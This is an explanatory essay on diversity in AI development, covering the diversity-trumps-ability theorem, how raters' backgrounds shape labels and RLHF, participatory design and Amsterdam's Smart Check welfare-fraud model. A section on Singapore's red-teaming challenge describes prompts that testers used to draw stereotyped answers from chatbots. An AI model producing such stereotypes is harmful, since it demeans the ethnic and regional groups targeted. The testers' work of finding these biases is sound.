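The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it and trivial once corrected. They had assumed that for every imperfect solution somebody could find a different one. But if two solutions are equally good, the group can switch back and forth between them and never reach the best. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a simple rule for breaking ties would fix this, but Romaniega points out that such a rule can't help a group stuck with two equally poor solutions when nobody knows how to improve on either. The theorem does hold if somebody can always find a better solution, but assuming this makes the conclusion even less surprising.

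Thompson's charge of triviality is harder to answer. The assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool will succeed and that the best member alone will sometimes fail, which immediately implies that the whole pool does better. The theorem also requires copies of the same solver. To illustrate this, she imagines choosing among six problem solvers by throwing a die. Fifty throws will very probably pick every solver at least once. To form the rival group, she throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best results, which will very probably be fifty copies of the same solver. An employer with six job applicants cannot form either group. Human copies would also behave differently from the theorem's solvers, since ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall.

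Hong and Page's simulation does not require clones, and Thompson reproduced its result. But she objected that it showed the benefit of randomness, not diversity. To test this, she formed groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, which counts the positions in which two lists of step sizes differ. These groups did worse than a typical random group.

The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability* (2019). Thompson's published data offer him some support, because her measure of diversity is poor. It treats (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6), two of the ten best solvers in her run, as completely different, although both use the same three steps in the same rotating order. A group could get the maximum score while using only 10 step sizes. The ten best solvers use only 10 between them, while the ten random solvers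 in her example use 19 of the 20 available. The random group could therefore look in many places that the best solvers could not, which is what most people would mean by diversity.

Romaniega also objects that small changes to the assumptions can reverse the theorem. In his version, a group stops when two members disagree and keep undoing each other's changes. A group whose members are very similar but never make anything worse then does better than a highly varied group in which one member makes one mistake. This version is no more realistic than the original, but it shows how much the theorem depends on the assumption that nobody does any harm. Romaniega still considers diversity one important factor among others.

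The theorem still offers a reasonable point about complementary skills, which is that a person with lower individual results may know what to do where the best person gets stuck. How often this happens depends on the task. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that the best solvers tend to resemble one another unless the problem is very irregular, so groups of experts may explore fewer possibilities. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises research finding that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. Building an AI system involves both estimation and difficult technical problems.

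The theorem is about cognitive diversity and does not involve sex or ethnicity. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people who confuse different concepts of diversity can draw unjustified conclusions, and it uses Hong and Page's model as one example. Applying the theorem to a team's demographic make-up would require separate evidence that, for example, men and women get stuck in different places. The correlated errors in the Columbia experiment provide a little evidence of this for one task.

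### How real teams combine their work

Most development teams build one system together, with each member making some of the decisions for everyone, rather than averaging separate models made by different members. If one engineer selects the training data and another writes the program that learns from it, the team has only one set of predictions, so there is nothing to average. Amazon built many recruiting models, but they were for different jobs and locations, not separate attempts at the same prediction.

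Engineers often combine several models into an ensemble. This usually improves accuracy, for the reason the formula gives. But the same few people commonly build all the models from the same data, so the ensemble benefits more from differences between methods than between people.

In the theorem, members take turns, which is closer to ordinary teamwork. In the examples that de Souza Santos and colleagues collected, one person's knowledge changed a design that the whole team shared. A third method is to work separately and then choose the best result. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared this with taking turns, using simulations and experiments with people, and found that the better method depended on the members' skill and the complexity of the problem.

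Discussion can undo the benefit of different opinions. Suppose the person who guessed 52 in the first example is a junior employee and the one who guessed 40 is her manager. If they write down their guesses separately, the squared error of the average is 16. If they talk first and she adopts his figure, it rises to 100 because the average no longer reflects her information, even though the team is as diverse as before.

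A company could get the statistical benefit by having two engineers build models separately and averaging the scores. This would cost more, and a combined score might be harder to explain to a rejected applicant. The company would not need to choose the engineers by sex, because it could measure directly how far the two models' errors overlapped. Two men who used very different methods might make a better pair than a man and a woman who had learned the same method.

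The company could measure those errors only if it knew the right answers, as the researchers did with the maths scores. Averaging also cannot correct a bad prediction target. If ten engineers from ten countries had each predicted patients' bills at the hospital that used cost as a proxy for need, the average would still have been a prediction of bills rather than need.

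## Who labels the data, rates the answers and tests the model

Many of the people whose judgements shape a language model never meet its engineers. Some label training examples, some compare the model's answers, and some try to provoke bad answers from it before release. A company could therefore widen the range of people who influence a product without changing its design team.

These workers have not been representative of the world's population. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the most popular website for labelling work. The study found that 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% in India.

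### How a vote erases a minority's judgement

Suppose a social network wants software that hides abusive messages. It asks ten people whether each of several thousand real messages is abusive, then trains a model on the labels.

One message contains a phrase that sounds friendly to most people but is an insult to a religious minority. Three of the ten raters belong to that minority and call the message abusive, while the other seven call it harmless. The company goes by majority vote, so it labels the message "harmless" and trains the model to treat the phrase as acceptable. The training data doesn't record that three raters objected, or that they belonged to the group the message was aimed at.

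Recruiting raters who mirror the population would not solve this, because a minority of the population would also be a minority of the raters. Suppose the group makes up 13% of the raters, all its members would call the message abusive, and nobody else would. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would then call it abusive less than 2% of the time.

The company could instead keep all ten ratings, train the model to predict what share of people would object to a message, and hide any message with a predicted share above 20%. That would protect the minority in this example, but it would also hide messages that three people in ten dislike for poor reasons. Or the company could ask only members of the group that a message concerns to rate it.

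### How much groups differ in their ratings

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues compared three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 online comments. The researchers chose two-thirds of the comments because these mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

The average differences were small. The odds that the third pool would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for LGBTQ raters. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the third pool would call about 19% toxic. African American raters did not differ significantly from the third pool on toxicity. They were more likely to see threats (the third pool's odds were 0.714 times theirs) but slightly less likely to see insults.

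Pools of raters can differ little on average and still disagree widely about particular comments. For about 12% of comments, the average rating from African American raters differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the same was true of LGBTQ raters. Their averages were sometimes higher than the third pool's and sometimes lower. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because two panels of five people from the same pool would sometimes differ by as much. But 71% of the comments with these large differences mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly.

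Raters' beliefs matter as well as their identities. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that conservative raters, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A company that balanced its raters by race but not by politics could still get skewed labels, and those labels could introduce prejudice about dialect into a model.

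### From comparisons to a chatbot's answers

Chatbots learn from preference ratings. A rater sees two or more answers to the same question and chooses the best or scores each one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' preferences. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

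Both methods can favour a majority even if nobody takes a vote. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. In theory, complete training changes how often the chatbot gives each answer as follows:

new ratio of A to B = old ratio × (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^(1/β)

Here β is a setting that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would give A about 4,800 times as often as B. Training normally stops before it reaches this limit, but it moves the chatbot in that direction, and the 30% who preferred B would seldom get that answer.

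Most datasets don't record who the raters are, which researchers need to know to study whose preferences prevail. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rate the answers. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be noise.

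Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. In the American data, the models chosen by all-White panels suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-White people less well. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three others.

### The same model trained on different people's ratings

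Choosing among finished models is different from training one. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, provide the most direct evidence that raters change a model's behaviour. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did for emotional awareness, meaning how well an answer took account of the user's feelings. (These percentages appear to refer to odds, so the gaps in average scores would be smaller.)

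The researchers then trained separate copies of each of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Copies trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than copies trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White people's ratings scored higher than copies trained on Black people's. These differences were statistically significant and ranged from roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

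Other decisions about the training had larger effects on toxicity:

| Change in the training | Further fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |

The last two changes are decisions about method, which engineers usually make. The voting result fits the example of the abusive message but may exaggerate the harm, because with about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, there would often have been no majority. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all.

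Black participants had already given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so their ratings left less to correct in the models. The results therefore do not show that their ratings made the models worse. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a chatbot that suited Black users could still score lower if the experts and GPT-4o-mini had different standards from theirs. The study shows that raters' identities changed the models, but not which version each group of users would prefer.

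In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a panel that resembled the public would produce a better model. From 1,394 PRISM raters they drew 145 by lottery, with quotas to match American adults in seven respects, including ethnicity, religion and age. They trained one copy of a model on the panel's ratings and another on those of all 1,394 raters. GPT-5.2 judged the answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had drawn up in an earlier project. The panel's model won 61.8% of the comparisons, although it had learned from a tenth as much data.

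The panel's resemblance to the public may not be the main reason for its success. The researchers also trained a model on everybody's ratings, giving more weight to people the lottery was more likely to pick. On average, the weighted ratings represent the same population as the panel, but the resulting model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. If representation explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have gained about as much.

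The panel's model was also trained on each of its comparisons about ten times as often, though it still ranked first when the researchers shortened its training. A different panel drawn by the same lottery might have done better or worse. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the American part of the study, so a British rater could fill a quota meant to represent Americans.

### Preferences that raters cannot express

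Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. For example, some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their religious faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer shown is secular, a religious rater's choice can't teach the model to mention faith.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of those preferences. On average, just 15% of sets of four ordinary answers included one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

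They then used an AI model to simulate raters who always favoured a particular kind of value. Fine-tuning on comparisons of ordinary answers barely moved the chatbots towards that value. Fine-tuning on comparisons of the more varied answers produced chatbots that beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A company could therefore recruit raters from every continent and still learn little from their differences if its engineers gave them four similar answers to compare.

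Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used the varied answers to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. An older dataset, HH, has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from only 115 people.

### Singapore's test in nine countries

Before releasing a model, developers may also ask people to look for prompts that produce harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. Testers need to think of such prompts and recognise the harm in the answers, and both may require local knowledge.

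Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised such a test in late 2024 on models that were already available. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION. Another 308 people took part online. The specialists first decided which biases mattered most in their own countries. India's group added caste to the list, South Korea's added physical appearance, and Vietnam's put stereotypes about northerners and southerners first. They then wrote the kinds of prompts ordinary users might write.

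One tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif, which are typically Chinese, Indian and Malay names. The tester recognised a local stereotype about each group's vices. An engineer who had never lived in the region would probably have missed it. But a model that assigned these names at random would produce the same combination one time in six, so someone would need to repeat the prompt many times to establish a bias.

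In another case, a tester insisted that the model choose the prettiest of three people from different parts of South Korea, and it chose the one from Seoul. The prompt had listed Seoul first, and IMDA warns that models may pick the first option when a prompt forces a choice.

During the in-person event, testers flagged 2,209 answers as biased. Annotators agreed that 49% of the flagged answers in English and 67% of those in regional languages were biased. Chia (2025), in *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*, reported that two out of three responses in regional languages were biased. This is a misreading, because the percentages cover only answers that a tester had already flagged and cannot show how often the models gave biased answers overall.

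The gap between languages is also uncertain. IMDA's staff graded the English answers, while an annotator for each country graded the rest, so differences between graders may explain part of the gap. Testers may also have been more skilled in their own languages. For some countries, harmful answers were easier to obtain in English, according to IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025).

There is little evidence that developers acted on the findings. A spokesman for AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION and took part as a partner, told Chia that its developers were studying the results to improve the model. Chia reports no response from the other three developers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next round, which tested whether apps leaked protected data and so did not check whether the stereotypes had become less common.

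### Disagreement within groups

People in the same group often disagree. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing three women with three other women could therefore change a label more than replacing them with three men.

A small average difference between groups can still affect a model, because individual variation cancels out over many ratings. Suppose men and women differ by 0.2 points on average, while people of the same sex typically differ from their own average by 1 point. The average of three raters has a random error of about 0.6, which is larger than the difference between the sexes. With 1,000 raters, the error falls to about 0.03, and the difference remains. One reason to be careful about applying studies of raters to design teams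 is that a group difference that is clear among 1,000 raters may be impossible to detect among five engineers.

Some disagreement between raters may not reflect their preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give ratings without a settled opinion. In two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A company that removes raters this way is also deciding whose judgement counts, even if it considers the step routine.

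### Who writes the instructions

Raters usually apply definitions that someone else wrote. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, candidates had to give the expected answer to at least 75% of the screening questions to take part. The researchers left out ambiguous questions about the groups they were studying, but a company might not be so careful. In Singapore, annotators had to mark every answer as either harmful or not harmful, although some wondered whether a sliding scale would have worked better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that fatigue and the design of the rating screen also affect people's judgements.

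Whether raters' backgrounds matter depends on their role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three. If raters only extend the designers' judgement to more examples, their backgrounds do not matter. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, the company needs people with the relevant knowledge, such as speakers of a dialect. If they have authority to decide how the model should behave, fairness requires that they represent the people it will affect. A company that claims public authority for its raters' choices would struggle to justify instructions that the raters could not question.

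Kirk and colleagues call raters' participation "thin" even in their own project, because the people who provide feedback rarely share in the benefits or profits.

### When an AI model does the rating

A company can avoid much of this expense by having an AI model do the rating. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2024 that the cost of human feedback was encouraging developers to simulate it. But an AI rater has also learned from people's judgements. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) found that reward models reflected the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's preferences was not enough to solve the problem.

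*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a paired test in which one recent reward model systematically scored the same answer higher when the user's prompt mentioned a White person or a man. A company that replaced its human raters with such scores could not correct the bias by recruiting a wider range of raters.

IMDA is also exploring automation, because finding and training human annotators was the hardest part of its project. It plans to turn the testers' prompts into benchmarks that developers could run on new models at little cost. The benchmarks would preserve what the 54 specialists knew, but would not detect a stereotype that none of the testers had thought of.

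## Consulting the people a system will judge

The testers in Singapore could report stereotypes in a chatbot, but nobody asked them whether companies should have released the chatbot. Participation, which involves the people a system will affect in its design, can give them more say. A city or company can use it instead of a diverse team or alongside one. The practice goes back to Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where employees helped design the technology they would have to use.

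### From being informed to holding a veto

Suppose a city plans to use software to choose which benefit applications to investigate. If the city only informed applicants, they could complain or go to court, but the design would stay the same. If the city consulted them, they might point out that the software treats frequent moves as suspicious, and that people fleeing a violent partner move often. Officials could then drop that feature or ignore the advice. Applicants with votes in the design group could change what the software predicts and which errors count most, and applicants with a veto could stop the project.

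In 1969, Sherry Arnstein ranked degrees of participation on a ladder. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes her warning that participation without redistributing power lets powerholders "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit.

Birhane and her co-authors, most of whom worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, describe three projects that gave participants very different amounts of control. In one, people help document a dataset by completing set tasks. They can improve the dataset but have little chance to question its use, even though a vision system that targets refugees harms them however good its data are. In another, more than 400 people from over 20 countries built translation benchmarks for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas and could object to decisions.

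The third project came closest to giving people a veto. In 2018 Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to share the recordings with companies. They could refuse because they held the data. A welfare applicant can't do the same, because a city will not pay a benefit to someone who withholds the information it asks for.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

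Amsterdam began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. The city gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw unusual access to the model and its results. Their joint account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the method and most of the figures.

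Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first step, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find a higher share of faulty applications. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

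The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see which features produced a score, something staff in the childcare scandal could not do.

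They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. These records could reflect earlier caseworkers' suspicions, and the city admitted that deciding whether an application deserved investigation was partly subjective.

### What welfare recipients said

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Under the municipality's rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015), this council could give advice whether or not officials asked for it.

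Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's reasons. The council thought treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and an early version of Smart Check did this by using the applicant's year of birth. The council also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, and thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities.

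The last objection rests on arithmetic as well as principle. According to the council's letter, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 applications, it would catch 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 97 others, so about four in five of the flagged applicants would be honest. It would also have processed data about all 1,000 applicants. The city could answer that Smart Check looked for mistakes as well as fraud, and that an early correction can save an applicant from having to repay money later. Caseworkers also investigated many people without finding anything wrong.

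The developers removed age and reduced the number of features, but they continued the project. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have supported it, because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said everyone on the council had opposed the project. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the burden of paperwork, officials' distrust of claimants, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living.

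A more diverse development team would have found it harder to make this objection. The city employed its developers to build a screening model. A developer who had once lived on welfare might have improved the model's features but not felt free to say that the project should not exist.

### The first bias and the attempt to remove it

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of people with a Western one, and it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

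The size of the gap depended on how one measured it. Lighthouse Reports gives these percentages for the original model:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who should not be flagged | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who were flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share (second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants. But the false positive rate (third row), which is the risk of being flagged for someone whose application was in order, was 70% higher for them. The gap is smaller in the second row because investigators had judged more of the non-Dutch applications to be faulty (about 60%, against 47% of the Dutch ones),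 so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be flagged by mistake. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found fault with 40 of 100 applications from people with a Western nationality and 60 of 100 from people with a non-Western one. If each faulty Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each faulty non-Western case as 0.83, both groups have 50 faulty cases. With the two weights reversed for the faultless cases, each group has 50 of those too. A feature that is merely more common in one group then no longer helps the model predict a fault.

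The method worked on the old data, where people with Western and non-Western nationalities were now wrongly flagged at almost equal rates. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened.

The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. The city had evidence at that point for its claim in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

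### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The pilot began in April according to the city's documents, but in June according to the journalists.) When Smart Check flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

According to the journalists, the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. One likely reason is that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If half the training cases but only 7% of real applications are faulty, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real risk of only about 9%. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

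The bias was harder to explain because it had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The correction for nationality may have been too strong for the new applicants, but the developers had made no correction for sex.

Chance may explain part of the difference between women and men. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a fair model would produce a gap of 22% or more, in either direction, about 16% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would fall to about 3%. A pilot of this size could therefore give strong reason to suspect bias, but not prove it.

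This may be why the city's account differs. openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and says the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The journalists' account is more convincing on performance because they obtained detailed results for each group. Comparisons with the old method are also uncertain because Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

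De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about a year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam had followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI and still had no model it could defend. But it found the problem within months through its measurements, whereas the Dutch benefits office had used nationality in its childcare model for years. The city then went back to caseworkers, even though it had found bias in their decisions in its own tests. It promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

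### How much the advice counted

The Participation Council's advice changed the features quickly but did not stop the project. The city ended it 20 months after the council's letter, when the pilot had produced results the alderman thought he could not justify. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, had also recommended stopping. openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the model's development, and says the concerns that ended the project reflected those of the council. That overlap doesn't show that the council's advice caused the decision.

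Amsterdam's elected city council had even less influence at first. It learned of the project only in March 2023, about a year and a half after the welfare recipients did. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. The council endorsed the decision to stop in April 2024.

The city council had already abolished the Participation Council in January because an evaluation found that it was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). That decision does not mention Smart Check.

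Dutch law requires cities to involve welfare recipients in policy, so Amsterdam created a new advisory council a year later. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) obliges the city's executive to weigh the council's advice explicitly if it arrives on time, normally within six weeks. City staff must explain policy questions to members and help them write their advice, which should make it easier for people without technical training to take part. But the executive appoints the members, and the council has no veto. To give other people a turn, the rules also exclude anyone who served on the old council, so van der Vliet would be ineligible.

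An amendment that October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), guarantees recipients or their organisations at least six seats on a council of up to twelve.

### Unpaid work, consultation for show and absent people

Critics had described several of these problems before Smart Check's pilot. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look legitimate. They point out that billions of web users already take part in machine learning, often without being asked. People who identify traffic lights to prove they are human may be labelling training data, and Google Maps predicts traffic from the movements of drivers' phones. Sloane and colleagues want companies to treat this as work by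 asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who agree.

Consultation also takes time, and organisations often pay little for it. Members of Amsterdam's new council get a capped expenses allowance, although they may spend as long on a proposal as a consultant would.

Workshops can become a performance when they are held only to get official approval. Sloane and colleagues give the example of cities that require workshops before granting planning permission, where experts may hold one and ignore what people tell them. Smart Check was only partly a case of this. Its developers removed features and accepted advice that improved the model, but they rejected the advice to abandon it.

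Consultation is also harder for companies because they want to sell the same product in many places. A firm might consult jobseekers in one city about a hiring tool, then sell it to employers in 40 countries where it has consulted no jobseekers. Sloane and colleagues argue that consultation has to fit its setting and that long-term partnerships need their own budget. Meeting both requirements would remove some of the savings that make software attractive.

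Birhane and colleagues ask who is left out of consultations. Those left out are typically the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. A council of 15 could hardly represent Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and Smart Check would also have assessed applicants who never became recipients. The council may still have been right about Smart Check, but its unanimity does not show what most applicants thought.

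Even successful participation can benefit people other than the participants. Companies could build profitable products from the translation volunteers' work and return little to the speakers. Birhane and colleagues also deny that a panel can replace democratic institutions, particularly where the state uses coercion. This is a good argument against giving welfare recipients a veto over all checks, because other residents have a legitimate interest in how the city spends public money, and an equally good one for telling elected representatives about a project before it is nearly finished.

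The benefits of participation are hard to measure, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Some, such as a sense of empowerment, may never fit into a cost-benefit analysis. But error rates could help show whether participation reduces biased responses. Nobody has compared the error rates of similar systems built with and without participation, and Amsterdam changed too many things at once to serve as such a comparison.

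### Letting affected people define fairness

Some researchers have responded to these criticisms by trying to improve participation. *Participatory AI* (2025) proposes a framework for adapting participatory design to large AI models. It offers principles and case studies but does not test whether the framework makes a system fairer.

A more specific proposal is to let affected people decide what a bias test should measure. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people with no AI training did this for a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. They first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard fairness measures and helped them turn their ideas into criteria a computer could check. Each session took about 95 minutes, and participants received a $20 voucher.

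The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied one of the standard measures, eight combined several, and six were new measures of the model's results. The other 18 concerned how the model used information, such as requiring that credit history count for more than any other factor. Participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a test of the concepts afterwards, so the subject's technical difficulty is not a good reason to leave people out.

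Their choices also differed from those of most experts. Of the 15 criteria that used a standard measure, only two concerned age or sex. One participant wanted equal treatment for unskilled workers, and some wanted to protect people with more than two dependants. The latter suggestion could have helped Amsterdam, whose bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. The journalists later found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag those who did.

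However, affected people can make the same mistakes as developers. Ten of the 47 criteria required the model to leave out certain features, such as sex or whether the applicant had a telephone, but as with résumés, other features could still act as proxies for them. It would be sensible to treat such criteria as evidence of what worries people, and then test whether applying them solves the problem.

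The study was also far easier than a real consultation. The researchers recruited participants through a university, at an average age of 31, and had them judge an imaginary lender. Nobody had to reconcile their criteria with anyone else's. In Amsterdam, correcting the model for nationality made it less fair to parents, so a group of welfare recipients might have had to choose between fairness across nationalities and fairness to parents. Luo and colleagues do not report that any lender changed its model as a result of the study.

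The exercise also started from the assumption that the bank would score people, whereas the Participation Council objected to the scoring itself. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could also be biased and miss some groups, but the people it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

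## Who is on AI teams, what authority they have and what rules ask

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could advise the city's developers but had no power over them. People on a development team are closer to the decisions, but they do not always have a say in what the team releases. Women and some ethnic groups are also scarce on AI teams, especially in senior posts.

### How many women work in AI

Most of the current figures come from the networking site LinkedIn. In August 2026 it published an analysis of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, which Carrier Management (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported on. The World Economic Forum (2025) and WomenTech Network, which collects statistics on women in technology, give other LinkedIn figures. The percentages differ partly because they are based on different groups of people.

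| Who is counted | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals, United States, 2025 | 34.3% | WomenTech Network |
| Members who list AI engineering skills, 2025 | 29.4% | World Economic Forum |
| AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 27% | Carrier Management |
| New hires into AI roles, United States, 2025 | 26% | WomenTech Network |
| Heads of AI | 20% | Fortune |
| "Members of technical staff", a common title at AI labs | 18% | Fortune |
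| Executives at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% | Carrier Management |

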